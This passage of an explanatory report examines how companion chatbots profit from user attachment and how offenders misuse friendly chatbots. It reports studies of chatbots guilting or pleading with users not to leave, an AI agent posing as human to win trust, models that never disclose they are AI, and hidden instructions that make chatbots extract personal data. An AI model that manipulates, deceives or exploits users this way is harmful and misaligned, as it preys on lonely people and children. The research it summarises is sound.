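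Even this trial would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of the emotional bond. To study the bond, a company could randomly give some new users a slightly less affectionate persona, keep the safeguards the same for everyone, and compare how the two groups fared over several years. Starting with new users would avoid changing a companion that someone already depended on.

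## How can companies profit from a user's attachment?

A company can earn money from an emotional bond by keeping the user talking, charging for closeness, using what the user confides, or advertising to someone who trusts the chatbot. None of this is wrong in itself; cafés and dance teachers also make a living from people who want company.

### When profit becomes exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes this from benefiting from a weakness, as a chess player does when an opponent leaves a gap. The victim may agree to the deal and even gain from it. Suppose a hiker dying of thirst in the desert agrees to pay a passer-by the $1,000 he charges for a bottle of water. The seller seems to have exploited her even though the water saves her life.

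It is hard to say exactly why. The seller hasn't taken most of the benefit. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer compares the price with what the water would sell for in a competitive market where neither side was unduly pressured or lacked information. By that standard, the hiker is better off than with no deal but much worse off than with a fair one.

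Suppose a woman pays $15 a month for a chatbot boyfriend. She knows it is a program, enjoys the conversations and can afford them, and rival apps charge about the same. By Wertheimer's test, this is ordinary commerce. A year later, the company notices how attached she is and raises her price to $60, while new customers still pay $15. She pays because no rival can sell her this boyfriend, with its record of their year together. In the 17th century, John Locke described a similar case in which a merchant who normally sells anchors for £100 charges a ship in distress £5,000. Locke thought this unjust, though he allowed merchants to charge everyone more where goods were scarce.

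A deal can also be unfair because of how one side gets the other to agree. Suppose the price stays at $15, but when the woman tries to cancel, the chatbot says losing her would break its heart. She renews out of pity for a program that, on the usual view, feels nothing. The company is also more responsible for her weak position than the water seller is for the hiker's, because its product helped create the attachment.

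Many people are in a similar position to this woman. An earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

### Pressure to stay

Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that a lonely customer wants to feel less lonely, while the company may earn more if she keeps needing its product. They accept that the two interests partly overlap, because people pay for services they value. The interests are most likely to conflict when a user wants to leave.

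People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, so the software can detect when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. A program wrote the user's side of the conversations, though the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The figures therefore don't show how often attached users get such replies.

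Some of the tactics are also milder than the word "manipulative" suggests. The most common, found in 34% of the manipulative replies, was implying, as a friend might, that the user was leaving too soon. If this tactic were not counted, at least 24% of all replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative, including guilt appeals and role-played restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

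De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly assigned reply, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies or a neutral one, then rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

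| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint at not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

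Every tactic kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages, which was almost zero after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective tactic, which more or less invites the reply "What is it?", added 82 seconds.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, probably because many wrote a quick objection and left. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening.

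Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app. The hint kept them on the app longest without having that effect. A company that tracks cancellations might therefore drop the two cruder tactics and keep the hint.

The participants had only just met the chatbot, so these tactics don't need an emotional bond to work. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas predicts in his later paper on attachment that people with stronger bonds will stay longer when a companion seems distressed, but this hasn't been tested.

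For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Some companions begged for love or started sexual exchanges that the user didn't want. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how common this behavior is, since it had few participants and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their experiences.

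### Chatbots that claim to need the user

A companion can also make people reluctant to leave by seeming to need them all the time. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 in a Reddit community for Replika users. Users often reported that Replika said it had been lonely and had missed them. One felt guilty about neglecting it and imagined it sitting by the phone. Another said their Replika "began to cry" when they explained they planned to delete it. They deleted it anyway, then asked the community how to cope with the guilt.

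Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, meaning that users consider the chatbot's needs and sometimes put them before their own distress. This makes dependence on a companion different from a social media habit, since few people feel that their news feed needs them. De Freitas argues that users who leave lose a source of comfort and also feel that they are abandoning someone who needs care.

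In the farewell experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues had suspected it might not, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship. The Replika posts suggest that guilt matters more once a bond exists, so brief experiments with people who have no bond with the chatbot may underestimate how well a plea works on users who do.

The posts don't reliably show how many users feel this way. Harmful experiences appeared in 218 of them and good ones in 144, but the researchers had searched for words such as "depression" and "lonely", and people may be more likely to post when something goes wrong. The chatbots were also much less capable than today's.

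Some users liked being needed because it made them feel valued. One said that they and their Replika helped each other get through the day. People get something similar from looking after a dog, but a dog needs walks whether or not anyone profits. A companion chatbot's loneliness exists only because the software produces it, and users can relieve it only by using the product more.

### Charging for closeness

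Replika has offered a "friend" for free and charged for a "partner" or "spouse". The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, notes that chatbot subscriptions often unlock sexual features or more ways to customise a companion. Users studied by Laestadius and colleagues said that Replika's maker moved many free features into its paid version in late 2020. Some users who couldn't afford it described losing a friend or partner.

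Other users defended the change with the reasonable point that the company needed income. Replika also didn't single out attached users the way Locke's merchant singled out the ship in distress. But existing users had formed their bonds when the features were free, so even a uniform price can put more pressure on them than on newcomers, who could see the price and leave before becoming attached. A company could avoid much of this problem by telling users from the start which features it might later charge for.

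*Playing Games with My Heart* found that all five companion apps it examined sold virtual currencies, which make it harder to see how much real money users are spending. If 1,000 gems cost $10 and a picture of the companion costs 70 gems, the user has to work out that the picture costs 70 cents, then add up a month of such purchases. One app, Linky, let users spend its currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity, which the paper classes as gambling. Replika and Nomi didn't make clear what a subscription included, and four of the five apps didn't make clear how to cancel one.

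These practices would be unfair even to customers who felt nothing for the chatbot, because they hide information that people need to judge a price. Attachment makes the practices worse because it gives people a reason to keep paying after they notice them. In the example of the $60 boyfriend, an attached user is charged more than a new one for the same service. There doesn't seem to be public evidence that any companion app does this.

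### Using what people confide

People tell companion chatbots things advertisers would like to know, for example that they are getting divorced or can't sleep. De Freitas said in WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* that users are more likely to disclose personal information to a chatbot they feel connected to. This fits Skjuve's finding that Replika users' trust and self-disclosure grew together.

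The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for online privacy, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in 2024. Muldoon and Parke report that more than 90% of them sold user data to third parties, which would mean at least ten. One collected information about sexual health, prescribed medication and gender-affirming care. Reviews of this kind rely heavily on privacy policies, which describe how a company allows itself to use data but don't show whether it has used a particular person's data in those ways.

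A user may have accepted the policy without reading it. Even someone who read it may later forget that a company receives what they confide, because talking to a companion feels like telling one person. A warm persona can therefore weaken the user's consent even if the policy is accurate.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not explained that use adequately and had no effective age check, but the fine wasn't for selling what users had confided.

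### Advertising to someone who trusts the chatbot

PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, and companies that make general-purpose assistants have since announced advertising plans too. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise advertisements, except those about sensitive subjects such as health or religion. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not show them near conversations about mental health.

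A labelled advertisement below a conversation is easier to recognise and ignore than a recommendation from the companion itself. If a chatbot that has comforted someone through weeks of insomnia says that a certain pillow might help, the suggestion sounds like concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a companion's apparent concern can become a way to influence the user.

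The same review says that a companion app's chatbot exploited users' romantic attachment to sell services or collect personal data. But it cites the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, which tested neither practice. There is also little direct evidence that closeness makes people follow a chatbot's advice, so the danger of sales talk from a trusted companion is plausible but unproven.

### Design or side effect?

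A chatbot can beg users to stay even if nobody designed it to. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative farewells came from developers' instructions, optimisation or an unplanned effect of training. Diel and colleagues likewise report that manipulation could be programmed intentionally or result unintentionally from training.

Most directly, a developer can instruct the model to keep users talking. Less obviously, a company can release two versions of a chatbot and keep whichever produces longer sessions. If the clingier version produces longer sessions each time, the product becomes clingier even though no employee asked for that. Training on raters' approval could have a similar effect, because a rater may find "don't go yet" affectionate.

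The chatbots may also be imitating fiction, since language models learn from stories full of lovers who plead and threaten. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also tested randomly chosen popular characters, many of which users may have written themselves. A possessive vampire character that grabs a user's wrist may be doing what its fans want. Such characters could partly explain the high rates of manipulation on PolyBuzz and Talkie, but Replika is not a collection of them and still used manipulative tactics in 31% of its replies.

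Flourish, a wellness companion, shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressure. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims shape how its chatbot behaves. But Flourish is only one app, and companies have less reason to make a wellness companion act like a jealous lover.

The reason a chatbot pleads with users to stay affects how much blame the company deserves. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiters must believe that their gain wrongs the other person, or be negligent in failing to realise it. A company that did not know its chatbot pleaded with users might therefore not be guilty of exploitation. That excuse is weaker once researchers have published the replies, and weaker still if the company has measured how much longer the pleading keeps people online.

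### What companies can reply

Character.AI told WIRED that it had not reviewed the farewell study and would welcome working with regulators. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond. But there are two serious arguments in the companies' favour.

A company that charges a flat subscription does not necessarily profit when users spend more time chatting, and it can even earn less. Suppose a customer pays $15 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 10 cents in computing. If she chats for 20 hours, the company keeps $13. If she chats for 120 hours, it keeps $3. OpenAI also said, when it announced its advertising test, that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

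Companies that charge a subscription have less reason to prolong each conversation, so they may not want people to chat for as long as possible. But they have plenty of reason to make the relationship hard to end, because users who are reluctant to cancel keep paying. If attachment keeps a customer subscribed for 24 months instead of six at $15 a month, her payments rise from $90 to $360. Advertising and virtual currencies can reward companies both for prolonging conversations and for making the relationship hard to end.

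The other argument is that adults may buy companionship. They already pay therapists, dating coaches and escorts. Nobody was obliged to offer the woman a chatbot boyfriend, so it seems odd to say that the company treats her worse by selling her one she enjoys than by leaving her alone. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. Most who write about exploitation doubt it, but even they have to consider that a ban could leave a lonely person with nothing.

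The freedom to buy company is a good argument for allowing an honest sale at a clear price. It does much less to justify a chatbot's false plea when a user tries to cancel, because that freedom includes the freedom to stop. A therapist who charges for her time still may not tell a client that she will fall apart if he doesn't come back.

### How to test these replies

Outside researchers could send the same goodbyes from free and paid accounts on one app to test whether subscriptions remove the pressure to stay. If chatbots on paid accounts plead just as often, how a customer pays makes little difference to the chatbot's behaviour. They could also express different degrees of affection from different accounts and compare the prices and offers each account receives.

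A company could test whether pressing users to stay when they say goodbye benefits them by giving a randomly chosen half a plain farewell for three months. Researchers would measure attachment at the start, then compare the two groups' sleep, mood, spending and cancellations. If people who received plain farewells spent less time on the app and felt no worse, the other group's extra time would have benefited only the company. The trial would also test De Freitas's prediction that the most attached users are harmed most.

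A company could test the claim that adults are freely buying companionship by showing subscribers their total spending for the past year in ordinary money and letting them continue or cancel with one click, with no message from the companion. If nearly everyone continued, that would support the claim. If many cancelled, hidden costs or the difficulty of leaving had probably kept some of them paying.

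None of these tests would reveal what a company intended. To learn that, investigators would need to see its instructions to the model, its training goals and the results of its internal experiments. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their chatbots and how they use what people tell them.

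## How do offenders use friendly chatbots for grooming and fraud?

Criminals can profit from a person's attachment too, and unlike a company they don't have to provide anything real in return. Talk of "AI grooming" or "AI romance fraud" often runs together three situations:

- **An offender uses a chatbot to win someone's trust.** For example, a fraudster has a language model write affectionate messages to a widow, who thinks they come from an engineer working overseas.
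- **An outsider tampers with or imitates a companion the user already trusts.** Suppose a woman has confided in a chatbot for a year. Someone gets into her account and changes the chatbot's instructions so that it asks about her savings.
- **A chatbot talks romantically or sexually with a child, and no offender is behind it.** A 13-year-old opens a role-play app, and a character written as an adult treats her as his girlfriend.

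If a chatbot talks sexually to a child with no offender behind it, that isn't grooming in the strict sense, because on the usual view a chatbot has no aims of its own and so can't intend abuse. The talk may still harm the child, but the police have nobody to arrest, and responsibility falls mainly on the company.

### Why romance fraud takes so much conversation

In a romance fraud, a fraudster befriends or courts a victim online for weeks or months, then persuades them to hand over money, often for a fake investment. The conversations have to be long because few people would send their savings to a stranger, and cheap because most of the people a gang contacts never pay. If each courtship took 30 hours and one in 100 led to a payment, the gang would spend 3,000 hours messaging for every victim who paid.

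*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) shows how gangs organise this work. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust. These workers then passed the conversations to senior staff, who took the victims' money. The researchers treat 87% as the share for scam work in general, although it comes from only that division.

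Because each courtship takes so much time, gangs soon drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. If chatbots made conversation cheaper, it could become worthwhile for gangs to keep courting these people.

Fraudsters already use language models to help human workers. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, make them sound more natural and draft replies. The researchers found these insiders through charities, survivors' networks and other contacts, so the sample can't show what share of gangs use AI. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, reports that fraud call centres also use AI to write conversation scripts, and increasingly use voice chatbots to screen victims before a human takes over.

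Gangs may not have automated the whole process of winning a victim's trust yet. Gressel and colleagues received no reports of an AI doing it without any human help. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. That obstacle will shrink if models get cheaper.

### A week of texting with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could win trust on its own. Volunteers, mostly from a university community, agreed to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger worked for the university and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers thought that both were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. Both strangers kept the conversation platonic and followed the same general approach,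 which the researchers had adapted from real frauds.

The 22 people who finished trusted the AI more. If there were no real difference, a gap in overall trust at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 140. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. They also rated the AI higher on reliability, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

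On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). The strength of this evidence depends on how many volunteers were persuaded by both. If the AI also persuaded all four people whom the human persuaded, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 32. If it persuaded none of those four, chance would do so about one time in six. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have found the AI's app more useful.

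The human partners had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers, with months of practice and the threat of punishment, would do better. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can outdo briefly trained staff, but not whether it can outdo a gang's best workers.

Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. One called it a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive". The AI may have done better partly because it was always attentive, while the staff were distracted by other things. This makes the comparison less even, but constant attentiveness is also one reason a criminal might use an AI.

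The 46% figure does not show how many people would lose money. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study left early, and those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than transferring savings, and gangs leave the final stage to experienced humans.

Earlier trials provided little evidence on whether people comply more with a chatbot they feel close to. In this one, greater trust and greater compliance went together, but the partners differed in so many other ways that trust may not have caused the compliance. The volunteers also believed their new friend was a person. Someone who knows their companion is a program might be more guarded when it asks for a favour.

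Some volunteers suspected the AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. They also accepted everyday excuses when it forgot a name. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. One volunteer said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues attribute the high success rate to hindsight, which fits the volunteers' accounts of noticing oddities and explaining them away.

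Existing safeguards did little to stop the deception. The researchers told three leading models to pose as a person, then asked them in ordinary words whether they were AI. None disclosed it in 300 attempts. Three widely used content filters also correctly identified none of 250 invented romance-fraud conversations, although one flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams. The early weeks of a romance fraud consist almost entirely of kind messages rather than the threats and demands found in a tax scam.

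### Chatbots that draw out personal information

People may also reveal personal information to a chatbot that they know is a program. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 adults to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of three openly available models with one of four approaches. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and the researchers explained the study's full purpose only afterwards. Software counted the personal details in each conversation.

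| Chatbot's approach | Personal details collected | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Fewest | Low risk |
| Asking openly | Most, roughly level with helping first | Risky and asking for too much |
| Helping first, then asking | Most, roughly level with asking openly | Risky and asking for too much |
| Asking while offering sympathy and support | More than ordinary conversation, fewer than the other two | Least risky of the three malicious approaches, and as trustworthy as ordinary conversation |

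Which approach works best for an offender depends on whether the measure is the number of details collected or their reliability. The blunter chatbots collected more details, but some were false. Zhan and colleagues checked some of the participants who admitted lying, and confirmed 40 cases by comparing their answers with other evidence, mostly their records on the recruitment site. Of these 40, 33 had talked to one of the two blunter types, four to the sympathetic type and three to the ordinary one.

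The researchers judge the sympathetic approach the most effective because it obtained mostly truthful answers without making people suspicious. A participant who used an openly inquisitive chatbot said, "I felt like I was being interrogated", while one who used the sympathetic version compared it to messaging a friend. But a few people found its human-like stories fake or unnecessary, and one asked why an AI needed to know such things.

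Conversation itself seems to make people disclose more. The researchers found that 24% of people given a voluntary form shared any personal information, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. The chatbots could also follow up on an answer, which a form can't do.

People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, though some mentioned their health or income. The whole study took about 20 minutes, which was too short for a lasting bond to form. It shows that a sympathetic manner helps a chatbot collect truthful information from people who have only just started talking to it. A chatbot that has been someone's companion for several years might collect far more, but this experiment couldn't test that.

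The study also demonstrates a possible crime rather than documenting an actual one. Its main practical warning is that the chatbots needed no special training. Zhan and colleagues changed only the hidden instructions given to each model, and some online platforms let anyone publish a chatbot with their own instructions.

### When someone interferes with a trusted companion

A criminal who takes over an existing companion chatbot wouldn't have to spend weeks winning the user's trust. The chatbot would keep its name, manner and memories, and the user would already be used to confiding in it. Users normally can't see a chatbot's instructions, so they may see no sign on the screen that someone has changed them.

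The experiments above support this fear only indirectly. Zhan and colleagues found that new instructions can make an ordinary model seek out personal details. Gressel and colleagues found that people forgave an AI's lapses once they liked it, so an imitation might not need to be perfect. But neither team tested a companion that someone already loved, and their results don't measure how often criminals interfere with one.

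Long attachment might also protect users, because they know how their companion normally talks. Replika users noticed at once when its maker removed erotic roleplay. But people who have been through several such changes may assume that odd behaviour is just another update.

### Romantic and sexual talk with children

A companion chatbot can begin a romance with a child by behaving as it does with adults. Its developer may have trained it to please users and stay in character, and it may not detect the user's age or adjust its behavior to it.

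In 2025, two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action (2025) and the Heat Initiative, ran the best-known test of this on Character.AI. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 of the app's characters. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. ParentsTogether Action reports that harmful behaviour sometimes began within minutes.

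That total combines sexual, manipulative, violent and racist content, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots* reports that nearly 300 of the interactions involved adult characters pursuing romance or simulating sexual activity. The characters often claimed to be real people. Digital Watch gives the supposed children's ages as 12 to 15, while the Washington Examiner says the accounts belonged to users aged 13 to 17.

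These results show that Character.AI's protections failed repeatedly, but like other safety tests with invented users, they don't show how often real children have such conversations. The groups also campaign for restrictions on these apps, and a different team might have counted fewer interactions as harmful. But Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* also reports that testers easily got around the protections Character.AI had designed for teenagers.

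An adult can be partly to blame for what a chatbot says to a child, even when nobody is directing the conversation. Users can write their own characters on Character.AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, describes one test in its report on AI (IWF (2026)). A character with "paedophilic and abusive tendencies" flattered a tester who was posing as a 15-year-old girl and asked her an intimate question. Somebody had presumably given the character those tendencies, and the company's software then ran it in a chat with a user who said she was a child.

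Not every chatbot fails in this way, since ChatGPT's mode for teenagers refused explicit sexual role-play in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

The IWF argues that sexual attention from a chatbot can confuse children about what is acceptable from adults, making them more vulnerable to human abusers. This is plausible, especially if the chatbot is also the child's closest confidant, but only a study that followed real children over time could measure the effect.

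### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, as Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports. The document, about 200 pages long, did forbid chatbots to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

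Meta said it had included the passage by mistake. But in a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office pointed out that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the document. The office also complained that Meta changed the rules only after Reuters made them public. A mistake that gets past so many reviewers suggests that the review was poor, or that the reviewers didn't see romantic talk with children as a serious problem.

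The rules are evidence of what Meta permitted, but they don't show how many children had such conversations. They weaken the excuse that sexualised talk is only an unforeseen effect of training, because people at the company had considered whether to allow it and written down their decision. Meta also made "Big sis Billie", the chatbot whose invitation led to Thongbue Wongbandue's fatal journey.

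About two weeks after the disclosure, Meta announced that its chatbots would no longer have romantic conversations with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity, according to The Decoder (2025). Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway acknowledged that the earlier rules had been inadequate. She said the new limits were interim and that more permanent ones would follow.

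### What police and child-protection bodies have recorded

Child-protection bodies have documented offenders using AI in several ways, most of which don't involve a child's bond with a chatbot. Some offenders make fake sexual images of real children and use them for blackmail, and the IWF has received reports from girls targeted this way. Its analysts have also seen offenders on the dark web discuss hiding their purpose from ordinary chatbots to get technical help setting up the software that makes abuse images.

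Other offenders talk to chatbots that play the part of a child. The IWF found such companion chatbots, and in two months of 2025 it acted on 17 reports of AI-made abuse images on one website that hosted chatbot characters. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of online child abuse in the United States, says people misuse AI to simulate grooming conversations, according to HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*. The IWF fears these conversations make abuse seem normal to the offender, even though no child takes part in them.

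Sources give much less detail about offenders who use a chatbot to befriend a real child. Europol says AI has improved the quality of offenders' grooming techniques, but gives no cases or figures. NCMEC warns that people can use AI to create fake accounts and contact children through them. The Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, says offenders can automate the grooming itself. These statements describe what offenders can do but don't show how many have done it.

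The published figures don't settle the matter, although several have risen steeply:

| What the figure counts | Latest number | Change | Why it isn't a count of grooming by chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC (2025) linking AI to child sexual exploitation, January to June 2025 | 440,419 | 64 times the number a year earlier | Covers every use of AI, including images |
| Reports to NCMEC of adults or others enticing children online, January to June 2025 | 518,720 | Up 77% in a year | Includes cases with no AI |
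| Childline counselling sessions on online sexual abuse, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,444 | Up 36% in a year | Includes cases with no AI |
| Childline sessions that mentioned AI or chatbots, April to September 2025 | 367 | More than four times an earlier six-month total | Includes any mention, whatever the child's concern |

The Childline figures come from the NSPCC, the British children's charity that runs the helpline. It published the larger figure in *Childline counselling sessions about online child sexual abuse rise by 36%* and gave the other to PoliticsHome.

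American enticement reports rose partly because the law changed. NCMEC explains that the REPORT Act of 2024 requires online companies to report enticement, as they already had to report abuse images. A 64-fold rise in AI-related reports within a year probably also partly reflects what companies look for and how they label it. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) reports that Childlight found a similarly steep rise in a November 2026 study, but warned that limited data and gaps in the law hide the true scale.

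Grooming by chatbot would be hard to count even if it were common. A child who receives a friendly message can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and may describe the sender to the police as a boy she met online. Investigators might learn that a model wrote the messages only from the offender's devices or accounts. Europol says offenders increasingly groom children on encrypted messaging apps, from which the police struggle to obtain any messages.

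## Who is harmed, and who is helped?

Trials usually report average effects, and an average of zero can hide large effects on individuals. Suppose 1,000 people use a companion chatbot for a month. It raises the wellbeing of 100 of them by half a standard deviation, lowers the wellbeing of another 100 by the same amount, and doesn't change that of the other 800. The average change is (100 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0, although 100 people are noticeably worse off.

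Harm to a small group can also be missed when nobody gains. If 50 of the 1,000 people lost half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots led to more signs of dependency but had no average effect on emotional health. That result was precise only to within 0.05, so the trial could have missed a fall of this size.

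Some people who use chatbots would have got worse anyway, so counting everyone who got worse doesn't show how many the chatbots harmed. Researchers can instead compare effects in groups they chose in advance, such as lonely and sociable people. But a team that compares 20 groups by the usual statistical standard should expect about one false positive.

### Short-term relief from loneliness

The best evidence of benefit comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of spending 15 minutes and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

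| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. The fall in loneliness after watching YouTube was not statistically significant, but that group had only 37 people, so YouTube may have helped a little too.

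A larger experiment tested what makes a chatbot comforting by having 1,381 people talk to versions of GPT-4 with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant, and hardly changed with a chatbot that would help only with arithmetic, grammar and converting units. Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did.

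The relief doesn't seem to build up. In a week-long experiment, participants were about six points less lonely after each day's chat than before it. But their loneliness fell no faster over the week than that of people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. De Freitas later described the benefit as acute rather than durable. This fits the two-week trial in which a chatbot reduced students' loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day did.

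The participants came from online panels and were not especially lonely on average, so the experiments do not show how much a companion helps someone who is severely isolated. They also do not show what happens after months of use.

### Thirty students who credited Replika with saving them

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more important possible benefit. In late 2021, the researchers surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said Replika had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

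These students know better than anyone how they felt, but they can't know what they would have done without Replika. Accounts of deaths after conversations with chatbots have the same weakness. The survey also had no comparison group of students who didn't use Replika and left out people who had quit within a month or had died. But Maples and colleagues counted only students who brought up the subject themselves, so others may have had the same experience.

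Replika in 2021 also differed from many of today's companion chatbots. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic conversations, and the app immediately referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to human help such as a crisis line. A chatbot that generates every reply without scripts may be more helpful than Replika was, or less.

Most of the students reported some benefit, such as companionship or handling stress better, but 37% reported none. Among the thirty, 37% said Replika had encouraged their contact with other people, while 13%, or about four students, said it had replaced some of that contact. For those four, the chatbot may have helped keep them alive but also reduced their time with friends.

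### Five kinds of user

Sorting users by how they relate to their chatbot can also show differences that an average hides. *Self-Expansion Through AI* used a statistical method to group 467 adults who use AI socially by how similar their answers were. The questions covered how useful and enriching they found the AI, how in tune with it they felt, how far they saw it as part of themselves, and whether they thought it could feel. The last two columns show scores from 1 to 7.

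| Group | Share of users | Loneliness | Sense of closeness and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Casually close | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Treats the AI as an object | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The most strongly bonded users were the least lonely, contrary to what many critics would expect. But there were only about 30 of them, and a person's group accounted for just 4% of the variation in loneliness, compared with 34% of the variation in closeness and care. The higher figure is less surprising because the closeness and care questions asked how talking to the AI affected the user's sense of connection.

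The survey also can't show that bonding made anyone less lonely. People with good friendships may bond more easily, and people whose companion made them lonelier may have stopped using it.

The researchers also did not measure dependence, which can occur in people who are content. They cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that sorted companion chatbot users into seven groups, one of them called "fulfilled dependent".

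Belief that a chatbot has feelings is also a poor indicator of a strong bond. On average, even strongly bonded users neither agreed nor disagreed that their AI could feel.

### What people with mental health problems report

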